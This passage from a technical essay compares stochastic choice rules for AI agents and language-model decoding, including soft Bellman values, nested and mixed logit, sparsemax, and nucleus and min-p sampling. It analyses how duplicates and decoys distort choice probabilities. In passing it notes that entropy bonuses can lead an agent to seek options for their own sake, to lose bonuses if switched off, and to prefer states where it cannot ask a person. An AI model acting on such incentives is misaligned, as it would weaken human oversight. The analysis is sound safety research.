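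This is the duplicate problem from single menus, but here the duplicates affect a choice made one step earlier. When there is no discounting and the agent knows where each action leads, following the soft Bellman equation is equivalent to applying softmax to complete plans. This example has nine plans, and the eight identical ones together get 83% of the probability.

Pitis's reason for valuing choice, that an agent can adapt to new information, doesn't apply here because no information could favor one exact copy over the rest. The bonus would be justified if each copy came with its own random payoff that the agent saw before choosing, since the best of eight draws tends to beat a single draw. Economists often read the formula that way, but an AI agent that gets its randomness from a random number generator receives no such payoff.

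Raising β above about 4.2 removes the advantage of the eight copies, but at β = 10, 149 copies are enough to restore it. The bonus also accumulates over time. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a room with eight buttons that do nothing is worth ln 8 / 0.01 ≈ 208 to the agent, more than the 200 it assigns to a room with one button that pays 2 at every step forever.

So an agent of this kind seeks states with more options for their own sake, whereas in the better-known argument about power-seeking, options are a means to reward. The agent also loses all its future bonuses if it ends the task or is switched off. However, the bonus is large only where several actions have similar values, so a state with a thousand actions, all but one of them terrible, gives almost no bonus.

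*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows the effect in a trained agent. In its toy problem, actions range from −1 to 1, and the first action leads to a good or a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. Soft actor-critic, a popular entropy-regularized algorithm, learned to go to the bad state. PPO, which the paper uses for comparison because it doesn't maximize entropy, learned to go to the good one.

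The agent gets little entropy in the good state because the narrow interval covers only a tenth of the range. This brings the good state's soft value down to about −0.6, compared with about −0.3 for the bad state. Caution about the penalty of 20 doesn't explain the difference, since a softmax policy in the good state would hit the interval almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the distortion can be arbitrarily bad. They can add states to any decision problem with continuous actions so that the entropy-regularized optimum at a chosen state matches any distribution, while the truly optimal policy stays the same. More training would not help, because the distortion comes from the objective itself. In a quadrotor simulation, soft actor-critic learned to follow a path under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where PPO could succeed. Zhang and colleagues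 don't reject entropy bonuses in general, because the added exploration helps on many standard tasks.

### Charging for the size of the menu

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, correct the value without changing the choice probabilities within a menu. At β = 1, they value a menu A at

V(A) = log Σ exp(v(x)) − κ log |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions and κ, the choice aversion parameter, sets the charge for size. With κ = 0 this is the soft Bellman value, and the agent always wants more options. With κ = 1 the eight copies are worth 0.5 again, and the agent prefers the single action worth 1. The preference switches at a κ of about 0.76.

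An agent with κ = 0 prefers the menu whose actions would have the larger total probability if it chose from all nine actions at once, while an agent with κ = 1 prefers the menu with the larger average probability. In that choice, the eight copies would together get 83%, or about 10% each, and the better action would get 17%. When choosing early doesn't bring the outcome any sooner, an agent with κ = 0 still prefers to choose early because it gets the bonus sooner, while an agent with κ of 1 or more prefers to choose late.

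With κ set to 1, a menu is never worth more than its best action, but its value still changes when some actions are duplicated more than others. A menu with one action worth 1 and one worth 0 has a value of 0.62. Adding seven copies of the better action raises this to 0.93, while adding seven copies of the worse one instead lowers it to 0.17. The agent also gains by removing actions it rates below average. If "ask a person first" is one of those, the agent has a reason to prefer states where it can't ask.

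The charge can also create decoys. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020) applies it to drivers choosing routes, and finds from GPS data that drivers behave as if they disliked junctions with many exits. In the model, adding a road can make an existing route more likely, which violates regularity. Suppose a direct route and a route through a junction are both worth 1, so each has probability 0.5. With κ = 1, adding a second exit at the junction, leading to a route worth −1 in total, raises the direct route's probability to 0.64.

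*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a different remedy, which is to reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the actions. Suppose there are three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Maximizing the entropy of the actions sends the agent to that state two-thirds of the time, while maximizing the entropy of the next state sends it there half the time. Eight copies that lead to the same place would then earn no bonus. However, the agent has to know which actions lead to the same place, and it would still collect a bonus for eight different destinations that are equally useless.

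## Random utility, noisy values and duplicate actions

Softmax favors an action that appears on the menu eight times because it treats each copy as if it had its own random noise added to its value. An agent can get exactly the softmax probabilities by adding one kind of random noise to every action's value and taking the action with the highest total. Other kinds of noise give other rules, some of which handle copies better.

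Economists call this family random utility models. The agent draws a score for every action it could face, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the menu, and takes the available action with the highest score. The scores of different actions may be correlated, but ties must have probability zero. *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (Saito, 2019) proves that the agent could equally draw a ranking of all the actions, since only the order of the scores matters. Three actions have six possible rankings, so a random utility model for them amounts to six probabilities that add up to one.

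Every such model satisfies regularity. Any ranking that puts x first on a menu also puts it first on every smaller menu that still contains x, so x cannot be more likely to be chosen from the larger menu.

Decoys therefore don't work on such an agent, as long as the distribution of scores stays fixed when new options appear. But random utility models don't guarantee a probability cap. For example, an agent that always draws the same ranking is a plain maximizer. And if the noise has a fixed size, a large enough error in an action's proxy value pushes its probability as close to one as we like.

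### The Block–Marschak inequalities

Some regular rules are not random utility models. Suppose an agent picks a from {a, b} with probability 0.5. Adding c lowers this to 0.4, adding d instead also lowers it to 0.4, and adding both lowers it to 0.2. We can fill in the other probabilities so that regularity holds on every menu, but no probability distribution over rankings produces these numbers. Under such a distribution, the rankings that place a above b but below c would have a total probability of 0.1, and so would those that place a above b but below d. Adding both c and d could therefore lower the probability of a by at most 0.2, but here it falls by 0.3.

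Block and Marschak generalized this argument in 1960. For every menu A and every action x on it, let

K(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B \ A| × p(x, B), where the sum runs over every menu B that contains A,

and |B \ A| is the number of actions in B but not in A. In the example, K(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1. In a random utility model, K(x, A) is the probability that x ranks above everything else on A and below everything outside A. A probability can't be negative, so every K(x, A) must be at least zero. When A leaves out just one action, this is simply regularity. With only three actions in total, regularity implies all the other inequalities too, which is why the example needed four.

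Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, showing that if no K(x, A) is negative, some random utility model produces the choice probabilities. According to Saito, Barberá and Pattanaik found the same result in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's.

*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) describes the K values as a flow through a network of menus, which also shows how to build the model. The construction starts with the full set of actions and removes one at a time, choosing each x on the current menu A with probability proportional to K(x, A). The order of removal is a ranking from best to worst. Because the total flow into each menu equals the total flow out, the probability of reaching A and then removing x is K(x, A). The agent picks x from A whenever x comes before every other member of A in the ranking. The probabilities of the rankings where this happens add up to the original p(x, A).

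Ten actions have 5,120 of these inequalities, far fewer than the 3.6 million possible rankings. But an auditor would need to estimate choice probabilities for every menu, and some inequalities combine more than 500 of these estimates, each with its own sampling error. The K values are more useful for theory. For example, *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that averaging two choice rules averages their K values. So an agent that tosses a coin to decide which of two random utility models to follow still fits a random utility model.

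### The noise that gives softmax

In the simplest random utility models, the score of x is v(x) + ε(x), where the noise terms ε(x) are independent and all have the same distribution. The noise that gives softmax has the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, in which

P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−βz)).

We can see why by converting each score into a waiting time T = exp(−β × score), so that the highest score becomes the shortest wait. With Gumbel noise, the probability that T exceeds t is exp(−t × exp(β × v(x))). T is therefore distributed like the waiting time for an event, such as the decay of an atom, that happens at a constant rate of exp(β × v(x)). When several such processes run at once, the chance that a particular one finishes first is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax formula. An exact copy of an action adds a process with the same rate, so the two together have twice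 the original rate.

Yellott proved in 1977 that no other independent, identically distributed noise gives a rule that satisfies Luce's IIA when there are three or more actions. His paper *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* also shows that other distributions fit Luce's axiom equally well if people only compare pairs.

Normally distributed noise, the older assumption in psychology, therefore violates IIA. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice*, calculate that with standard normal noise an action worth 1 beats an action worth 0 with probability 0.76, or odds of about 3.2 to 1. On a menu of actions worth 0, 1, 1 and 2, they find probabilities of 0.033, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.617, so the odds of either action worth 1 against the action worth 0 rise to 5.3 to 1. An engineer who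 adds normal noise to an agent's scores gives up constant odds, although the rule remains regular.

### Thompson sampling

The noise can also come from the agent's uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, a popular method of exploration, the agent has a probability distribution for the value of each action. It draws one value per action from these distributions and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best one available. As long as the agent's beliefs don't depend on the menu, this is a random utility model.

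Pitis gives an example in which it violates IIA. The agent believes that a is worth 2 or 5, that b is worth 0 or 4, and that c is worth exactly 3. The two values of a are equally likely, as are those of b, and a and b are independent. That leaves four equally likely draws:

| Draw for a | Draw for b | Choice from {a, b} | Choice from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a | c |
| 2 | 4 | b | b |
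| 5 | 0 | a | a |
| 5 | 4 | a | a |

Without c, the agent picks a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. Adding c lowers a's probability to 1/2 and leaves b's at 1/4, so the ratio falls to 2. All of c's probability comes from a, because c wins only when a and b both draw low values, and a would have won those draws without c. This response to c is reasonable, but keeping the odds constant would require the agent to pick b less often too, even though c never wins a draw that b would have won.

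Thompson sampling can also violate monotonicity. On the larger menu, b and c are equally likely to be chosen, although c is worth 3 on average and b only 2. The violation is worse when the agent chooses between an action certain to be worth 1 and a gamble that is worth 1.1 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. It takes the gamble 60% of the time, because the size of a losing draw doesn't affect the choice. Pitis notes that better actions are always more likely to be chosen if the beliefs about all actions have the same shape and spread, as with normal distributions of equal variance. Even then, there is no cap on an action's probability. As evidence accumulates, the beliefs narrow and the agent comes to maximize whatever its evidence measures, even if that is a flawed proxy.

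The effect of adding a duplicate depends on whether the agent believes the copies have the same value. Suppose we add a′, a copy of a, to {a, b}. If the agent draws separate values for a and a′, b wins only when a and a′ both draw 2 and b draws 4, so b's probability falls from 1/4 to 1/8. But if the agent knows that a and a′ must have the same value, it draws that value once and, if it beats b's, tosses a coin to choose between a and a′. Then b's probability stays at 1/4, and copy invariance holds.

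### The red bus and the blue bus

In the usual version of Debreu's objection to Luce, a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. The commuter doesn't care about color and chooses evenly between the two buses when there is no train. Luce's axiom now requires a probability of 1/3 for each option, so adding a bus that differs only in color makes the commuter take the train less often. We would expect the train to keep its 1/2 and each bus to get 1/4.

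No set of weights can avoid this. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) point out in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that a Luce rule can't even approximate the commuter's expected behavior. To prove that the conflict between Luce's IIA and copy invariance is general, suppose a and b both have positive probability on {a, b}, and let s be the probability of a.

- Under Luce's IIA, the odds of a against b after adding a′ are still s / (1 − s).
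- Under copy invariance, a has probability s/2 and b still has 1 − s, so the odds are (s/2) / (1 − s).
- These are equal only if s = 0, but s is positive.

The proof makes no assumptions about values or noise, so tuning β can't help.

Pitis applies the objection to a language model that chooses among 11 candidate replies of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one reply, and the eleventh is different in substance. Softmax gives each of them 1/11, so the paraphrases get 91% between them and the distinct reply gets 9%. For an even split between the two ideas, the distinct reply would have to be better by ln 10 / β, or about 2.3 when β is 1. The number of paraphrases usually reflects how the system generated its candidates, which says little about which idea is better. (Near-duplicates also distort the reward models that developers train on human comparisons.)

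### Correlated noise and nested logit

One remedy is to correlate the noise of similar actions. For example, we can give each paraphrase a score of

v(x) + √ρ × g + √(1 − ρ) × ε(x),

where g is a standard normal draw that all the paraphrases share, ε(x) is a separate one for each, and ρ is the correlation between their noise terms. The distinct reply gets an independent standard normal draw. If ρ = 0, its probability is 9%, as under softmax. It rises to 20% at a correlation of 0.5, to 36% at 0.9 and to 46% at 0.99, and reaches 50% only at 1. Even a small amount of separate noise helps the paraphrases, because the highest of ten draws tends to be well above average.

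The rule is still regular, but it needs a correlation for each pair of replies, and 11 replies have 55 pairs. The probabilities usually have no simple formula, so the designer has to estimate them by simulation or settle for drawing samples.

Nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, does have simple formulas. The designer sorts the actions into groups, called nests. The agent chooses a nest first and then an action within it. Each nest N has its own inverse temperature β(N) and the value

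V(N) = (1/β(N)) × log Σ exp(β(N) × v(x)), where the sum runs over the available actions x in N.

V(N) is the menu value of nest N from the soft Bellman equation. The agent chooses nest N with probability proportional to exp(μ × V(N)), where μ sets how strongly it favors nests with higher values, and then applies softmax with inverse temperature β(N) inside the nest. If μ equals β(N) for every nest, the result is ordinary softmax. Setting μ below β(N) has the same effect as correlating the noise of actions within a nest.

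With ten equally good paraphrases in one nest and the distinct reply in another, the odds of choosing any paraphrase over the distinct reply are 10^(μ/β(N)) to 1. The distinct reply has a 9% chance of being chosen when μ/β(N) is 1, 24% when it is 0.5, and 44% when it is 0.1. Luce's IIA still holds between two paraphrases, but not between a paraphrase and the distinct reply.

Coming close to copy invariance therefore requires β(N) to be much larger than μ, which makes the agent optimize hard within each nest. With μ = 1 and β(N) = 10, a paraphrase that the proxy overrates by 0.5 gets 94% of its nest's probability, compared with 15% if β(N) were 1. This is dangerous if a nest contains one harmful variant that scores slightly too high. Setting μ larger than β(N), however, can violate regularity. Suppose μ is twice β(N) and the agent chooses the distinct reply over a single paraphrase with odds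 of 10 to 1, so the paraphrase has a probability of 9%. Adding an exact copy of the paraphrase quadruples the nest's weight, which raises the original's probability to 14% and gives the copy the same probability.

Sudano (2025), in *Categorize and randomize*, studies a stricter form of grouping, in which the probability of choosing a category depends only on which categories are on the menu, not on which options they contain. If the agent gives two categories equal chances and chooses evenly within each, the distinct reply gets 50% and ten paraphrases get 5% each. With a thousand paraphrases, the distinct reply still gets 50%. The key condition, which Sudano calls C-Neutrality, is that once a category has an option on the menu, adding more of its options doesn't change the probability of choosing anything outside it. If both stages, choosing a category and choosing within it, are random utility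 models, so is the whole rule.

However, a category then keeps its probability even if its only good action disappears. In Sudano's interpretation, the agent commits to a category before considering the actions in it. This makes sense for paraphrases, which are about equally good, but not for broad categories such as "send an email", where the best and worst actions may differ greatly in quality. Nested logit handles broad categories better because V(N) rises with the quality of the actions in N.

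### Choosing by attributes

Both kinds of grouping assign each action to a single group. Gul and colleagues allow overlaps by describing each action as a bundle of attributes. In their attribute rule, the agent first draws one of the attributes present on the menu, with probability proportional to the attribute's value, and then draws an action that has it. The formula is

p(x, A) = Σ [w(i) / W(A)] × [n(i, x) / n(i, A)], where the sum runs over the attributes i present on the menu A.

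Here w(i) is the value of attribute i, and W(A) is the total value of the attributes present on the menu A. n(i, x) measures how strongly action x has attribute i, and n(i, A) is the sum of n(i, x) over all actions x on the menu. The rule is regular because adding an action can increase the denominators W(A) and n(i, A) but leaves the numerators for x unchanged.

For example, suppose the attribute of being a bus has a value of 3 and the attribute of being a train has a value of 2. When the menu has one bus and the train, the agent chooses the bus with probability 0.6. When it has three buses and the train, the agent chooses each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. The train is then likelier than any one bus, although each bus is likelier than the train when only those two are on the menu. Monotonicity fails, as it must under copy invariance when there are enough copies.

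Overlaps matter in another of their examples, which has three airlines and two equally attractive destinations. One airline flies to both destinations, and each of the other two flies to a different one. Against either smaller airline, the larger one is chosen with probability 3/4. The traveler always chooses it after drawing the destination the smaller airline doesn't serve, and chooses it half the time otherwise. With all three on the menu, its probability is 1/2, whereas Luce's rule would give it 3/5. The two smaller airlines together duplicate the larger one, but neither does so alone, so no division into separate groups describes the situation.

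Gul and colleagues characterize the attribute rule by two axioms, assuming a sufficiently rich variety of options. The first is that adding a duplicate of an option already on the menu doesn't change the probabilities of options that have nothing in common with it. The second, a weaker form of Luce's independence, is that if a does better than b against one set of rivals, it must also do better against any other set, provided neither set overlaps with a or b. They also prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model and that attribute rules can approximate every random utility model, so the form of the rule excludes almost nothing that random utility allows. The rule's behavior therefore depends on which attributes the designer chooses. If each action has just one attribute, shared with no other action, the attribute rule reduces to Luce's rule and has the same problem with duplicates.

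For Gul and colleagues, whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, not on the objects. A commuter who cares about color treats the red and blue buses as different options. An economist can infer which attributes matter to a person from that person's choices, and Sudano shows how to recover categories from choice data. A designer who is still writing an agent's choice rule has no such data and must decide which options count as duplicates.

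A designer can wrongly treat different actions as duplicates, or duplicates as different actions. If the designer treats "delete the temporary files" and "delete the files" as paraphrases and the agent chooses evenly between them, the destructive command gets half of the probability meant for the harmless one. If the designer treats real paraphrases as slightly different, the number of paraphrases affects the probabilities again. Suppose there are two ideas, each with a value of 1, and the wording of each reply adds a value of 0.1. If one idea has ten paraphrases and the other has a single reply, the single reply gets 35%. With a hundred paraphrases, it gets 9%. An attacker can't promote an idea under such a rule with exact copies, but can still submit many versions that differ just enough to count as new.

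When the agent can predict outcomes, the safest way to handle exact duplicates is to merge actions that have the same outcome, because this test doesn't depend on anyone's sense of similarity. No such test exists for near-duplicates, but nested logit at least makes the compromise explicit in the ratio μ/β(N), provided the designer also limits β(N).

### Unrelated decisions and mixed logit

A mixed logit rule draws β from a distribution that is the same for every menu, then applies softmax with that β. The rule is an average of random utility models, so it is also a random utility model and therefore regular, but it generally violates IIA. For example, let β be either 0 or ln 9 with equal probability, and let a, b and c be worth 1, 0 and −1. The odds of a against b are 2.3 on {a, b} and 2.8 on {a, b, c}.

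Sandomirskiy and colleagues derive mixed logit from an axiom about unrelated decisions. Suppose an agent has to choose a search tool and a format for its log file, and the value of each combination is the sum of the two separate values. We could model this as two separate menus or as one menu of combinations. Their axiom, independence of irrelevant decisions, requires the probability of choosing each tool to be the same in both cases. Adding independent normal noise to the value of each option violates this axiom. If the agent chooses only between a tool worth 1 and a tool worth 0, it picks the better tool with probability 0.76. If each option instead combines one of these tools with a log format worth 1 or 0, the probability rises to 0.79.

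Mixed logit rules are provably the only rules that satisfy this axiom together with monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity here is the weak form, in which equally good actions are equally likely to be chosen. Continuity means small changes in value cause only small changes in probability, which rules out strict maximization.

The proof is short if we also require the agent to make unrelated decisions statistically independently. Suppose a is better than b by 3. Add three identical side decisions, each between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1, which the agent picks with probabilities q₀ and q₁. Choosing a and the worse option in every side decision gives the same total value as choosing b and the better option every time. By monotonicity these combinations are equally likely:

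p(a) × q₀³ = p(b) × q₁³.

The odds of a against b are therefore (q₁/q₀)³. For a gap of d they are (q₁/q₀)ᵈ, which is softmax with β = ln(q₁/q₀). This derivation doesn't use Luce's axiom. When they don't require statistical independence, Sandomirskiy and colleagues imagine endless repetitions of each decision and apply a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem implies that the choices are independent once we fix some random quantity, and here that quantity is β.

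Mixed logit restricts the agent's behavior more than the axioms suggest. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 2 and 7, and the agent picks the worst one 5% of the time. Monotonicity alone implies only that it picks the best one at least 47.5% of the time. Mixed logit raises that minimum to 83.8%, which is the probability softmax would give.

The same result works in reverse, which matters more for safety. If a mixed logit agent and a softmax agent pick the best action equally often, the mixed logit agent picks the worst action at least as often as the softmax agent. A mixed logit agent that chooses uniformly half the time and almost perfectly otherwise picks the best of these three actions 67% of the time and the worst 17% of the time. A softmax agent that also picks the best action 67% of the time picks the worst only 13% of the time.

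Errors also tend to occur together, because choices in unrelated decisions are never negatively correlated under mixed logit. Suppose this agent draws β once and uses it for two yes-or-no decisions, getting each wrong 25% of the time and both wrong 12.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, both decisions would be wrong only 6.25% of the time. A designer who assumes independence would therefore overestimate how well one of the agent's decisions checks another.

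Mixing over β doesn't help with duplicates. Independence of irrelevant decisions applies only when every action comes in the same number of versions, such as each tool with each log format, so it doesn't restrict cases where one reply has ten versions and another has one. But monotonicity alone requires eleven equally good replies to have probability 1/11 each, so the ten paraphrases together get 91% again.

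The version of the theorem for values with several components is less restrictive. Each action has a list of numbers instead of a single value, and the agent draws a weight for each component. Monotonicity applies only when one action is at least as good as another in every component. Suppose the paraphrases have the values (1, 0), the distinct reply has (0, 1), and the agent uses the weights (5, 0) or (0, 5) with equal probability. The distinct reply now has a 47% chance of being chosen against ten paraphrases. But someone has to choose the components, and the protection weakens as paraphrases are added, with the chance falling to 6% against a thousand. Doubling the weights to 10 raises this to 48%, but also brings the agent closer to outright maximization.

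## Truncated and mixed rules: ε-greedy, sparsemax, top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

Mixed logit averages softmax rules with different values of β. The most familiar exploration rule in reinforcement learning, ε-greedy, averages the two extremes, β → ∞ and β = 0. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it values most, and with probability ε it picks uniformly from the whole menu. If ε = 0.3 and the agent values a more than b, it chooses a from {a, b} with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 and b with probability 0.15, odds of 5.7 to 1. Adding an action c that it values less than a reduces each action's share of the uniform draw to 0.10. The probabilities of a and b fall to 0.80 and 0.10, and the odds rise to 8 to 1, which violates Luce's IIA. The rule is still regular, because it averages two random utility models, uniform choice and maximizing with random tie-breaks.

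Strict monotonicity also fails, since b and c get 0.10 each, but the total probability of exploring is fixed. On the earlier menu with one good action and 1,000 bad ones, the softmax agent chose a bad action 87% of the time. An ε-greedy agent that rates the good action highest does so at most 30% of the time, however many bad actions there are. However, it ignores how bad they are, and would take c just as often if c were worth −1,000. It also takes the top-rated action at least 70% of the time, so it does not protect against a proxy that overrates a harmful action.

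### Sparsemax

Like softmax, sparsemax maximizes expected value minus a penalty on the probabilities. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show how the penalty determines whether a rule can exclude actions. The slope of softmax's penalty, p log p, falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so giving a little probability to an action that has none always raises the objective.

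Sparsemax uses half the sum of the squared probabilities instead, multiplied by a weight λ. That penalty has a finite slope at zero, so some actions can end up with no probability at all:

p(x) = max(0, v(x) − η) / λ.

The threshold η makes the probabilities add up to one. To find it, we sort the actions from highest to lowest value and compute (sum of the top k values − λ) / k for each k. The threshold is the result for the k where the kth value is above that result and the next value isn't.

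With λ = 2, which is equivalent to halving the values and setting λ to 1, the threshold on {a, b} is −0.5. Then a has probability 0.75 and b has 0.25, as under softmax with β = ln 3. Action c is worth −1, which is below the threshold, so adding it doesn't change these probabilities. Adding a copy of a raises the threshold to 0 and reduces b's probability from 0.25 to zero, compared with 0.143 under softmax.

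Sparsemax is regular, because a new action can raise η but never lower it. It violates IIA, though the standard menu doesn't show this. If the third action were worth 0 instead of −1, the odds of a against b would rise from 3 to 4. Pitis measured such violations across the Tsallis family, a range of penalties that includes those of softmax and sparsemax. He fixed a and b at 1 and 0, drew the values of the other actions at random 500 times, and recorded how much the log odds of a against b varied. They stayed constant only under softmax. In rules that can assign zeros, the odds grow without limit as the probability of one of the two actions approaches zero.

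### Three ways to cut a list

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many systems sort the candidate tokens by probability, keep the top of the list and rescale what remains to add up to one. The common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
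- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the likeliest token's.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling because no single k suits every context: a small k excludes most of the reasonable continuations when there are many, and a large k admits nonsensical ones when only a few are reasonable. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommended a fraction of 0.05 to 0.1.

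Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, compare about a dozen such rules and find that nearly all keep the most likely tokens down to some cutoff, which makes them weakly monotone. One exception is locally typical sampling, which keeps tokens that are about as surprising as the average. At one setting it excluded the most likely token on 8.8% of the steps they logged, so it is not even weakly monotone.

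The table applies each rule to the standard menus. The three truncation rules start from the softmax weights of 3, 1 and 1/3.

| Rule | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | {a, a′, b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| Sparsemax, λ = 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| Top-2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.7 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
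| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |

The nucleus row shows a violation of regularity. On {a, b}, action a has probability 0.75, which alone reaches the 0.7 threshold, so the rule cuts b. Adding c lowers a's probability to 0.692, just below the threshold, so the rule keeps b too. Adding c, which the agent never chooses, therefore raises the probability of choosing b from 0 to 0.25, which cannot happen in any random utility model.

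Under min-p, adding an action can raise the probability of an existing one, but this requires a larger menu. Suppose one action has weight 1, ten have weight 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.2 times the largest weight. All eleven pass, and their weights add up to 4, so the first action has probability 1/4. Adding an action of weight 2 raises the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4, which removes the ten small actions and raises the first action's probability to 1/3.

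Top-k is always regular. A larger menu can push an action off the shortlist only by replacing it with a better one, so the total weight on the shortlist never falls. But top-k isn't always a random utility model. Take four actions of nearly equal value and k = 2. The third-best has a probability of about 1/2 against the fourth. Its probability stays at about 1/2 if we add either the best or the second-best, but drops to zero if we add both. This violates a Block–Marschak inequality, since 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 is negative.

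### What a shortlist has to satisfy

Economists call a rule a general Luce model if it first draws up a shortlist and then chooses from it in proportion to fixed weights. All three truncation rules have this form when the actions' values are fixed. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* gives two conditions for regularity when the shortlist consists of the actions above some threshold, which may change from menu to menu:

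- Property α: an action on the shortlist of a large menu is also on the shortlist of every smaller menu that contains it.
- Property θ: if one menu contains another and their shortlists overlap, the larger menu's shortlist is at least as long.

Together, α and θ guarantee regularity for all weights that agree with the cuts. Weights agree with the cuts if any action the rule keeps weighs more than any action it drops from the same menu. If either property fails, some such weights violate regularity. Top-k satisfies both. Min-p satisfies α but not θ, since adding one strong action reduced the shortlist from eleven actions to two. Nucleus sampling violates α, because b is on the shortlist for {a, b, c} but not for {a, b}.

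The paper also proves that as long as α holds, an added option that causes a violation of regularity makes the agent better off by its own values. For any level of value, the agent is at least as likely as before to choose something at least that good. When α fails, an added option can make the agent worse off. In the table, for example, adding c under nucleus sampling lowers the average value of the agent's choice from 1 to 0.75. Min-p's violations are therefore more benign, provided the values are right. If the action of weight 1 in the min-p example is harmful and the proxy overrates it, adding the stronger action still makes that harm more likely.

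Min-p also belongs to a narrower class, the threshold Luce rules, which *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) introduced. Under such a rule, each action has a range of utilities. The agent eliminates any action whose whole range lies below another's, then chooses each remaining action with probability proportional to a single utility from its range. Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 is the case in which an action of weight w has the range from w to 5w.

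Horan shows that a rule has this form exactly when it satisfies two conditions from Luce's 1959 book. The first is a form of transitivity. If x is at least as likely to be chosen as y when only those two are available, the same holds for y and z, and one of those two choices is certain, then x is certain to be chosen over z. The second is Luce's axiom in its original wording, which includes an often forgotten clause about zero probabilities. If an action would never be chosen in a pairwise choice against some other action on the menu, removing it must leave the other probabilities unchanged. The product form applies only to menus without such actions.

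Min-p satisfies the original axiom but can violate regularity, so the original axiom doesn't imply regularity, although the ratio form with positive probabilities does. Nucleus sampling also fails the original axiom. At p = 0.7 it never chooses c from {b, c}, so under the axiom removing c from {a, b, c} should change nothing, but removing c eliminates b.

### Is cutting the tail safer?

The argument for truncation is that many bad actions can be likely in total even if each is unlikely. On the menu with one good action of weight 148 and 1,000 bad ones of weight 1, nucleus sampling at 0.9 must keep 886 bad actions to reach its target, so the agent still chooses a bad action 86% of the time. Top-40 sampling reduces this to 21%. Min-p sampling at 0.05 cuts every action with weight below 7.4, which removes all the bad ones.

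Nguyen and colleagues show the same difference in a language model completing a sentence about how rainbows form. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at a temperature (1/β) of 1, but only 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, nucleus sampling raises this only to 38.2%, while min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight", with probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

The evidence that min-p improves a model's work is weak. On grade-school math problems at a temperature of 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues report 18.4% correct answers with min-p and 0.7% with nucleus sampling. But the best score for either rule was 36.1%, from nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Min-p does protect against a temperature that is set too high, but lowering the temperature also works. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzes the original human ratings and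 finds a significant advantage for min-p in one of twelve comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. It also reruns the math benchmark on nine models with equal tuning for each rule, and min-p's advantage disappears.

Benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to distinguish such rules. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p and nucleus sampling with shared random draws, so that each pair of texts stayed identical for as long as possible. Within 1,024 tokens, 93.5% of the pairs had diverged, although the rules barely differed in accuracy. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes 8 to 32 samples per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on a fourth.

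The main drawback of truncation is that whether it excludes an action depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose a is a plan to act at once and b is "ask the user first". Under top-2 or sparsemax, listing the plan in a second wording removes the option of asking. Now suppose b is dangerous and the agent uses nucleus sampling at 0.7. An auditor could watch a million choices from {a, b} without seeing b once, yet after someone connects a useless tool c, the agent picks b a quarter of the time. A safety filter that removes c prevents this only if it runs before the truncation. If it runs afterward, the agent still picks b a quarter of the time.

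A fixed cutoff on the raw values would avoid all this, since no other option could move it. It works for an agent whose values have a stable meaning, but a language model's token scores have no natural zero, so the usual rules compare each token with the others. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) removes the dependence on temperature by cutting where the sorted scores drop steeply, but the position of the drop still depends on which scores are in the list.

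Truncation also removes some good options. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) counts how often human writers use tokens that a given rule would exclude, and argues that this exclusion is systematic. Even a rule that excludes just 1% of a writer's tokens, independently of one another, can reproduce only 13% of that writer's 200-token passages. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which treats truncation as a way to remove the probability that training gives to unsuitable tokens, finds that nucleus sampling removes too many tokens when the model is confident. It also concedes that it is very hard to work out which kinds of text these rules make impossible.

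### From tokens to actions

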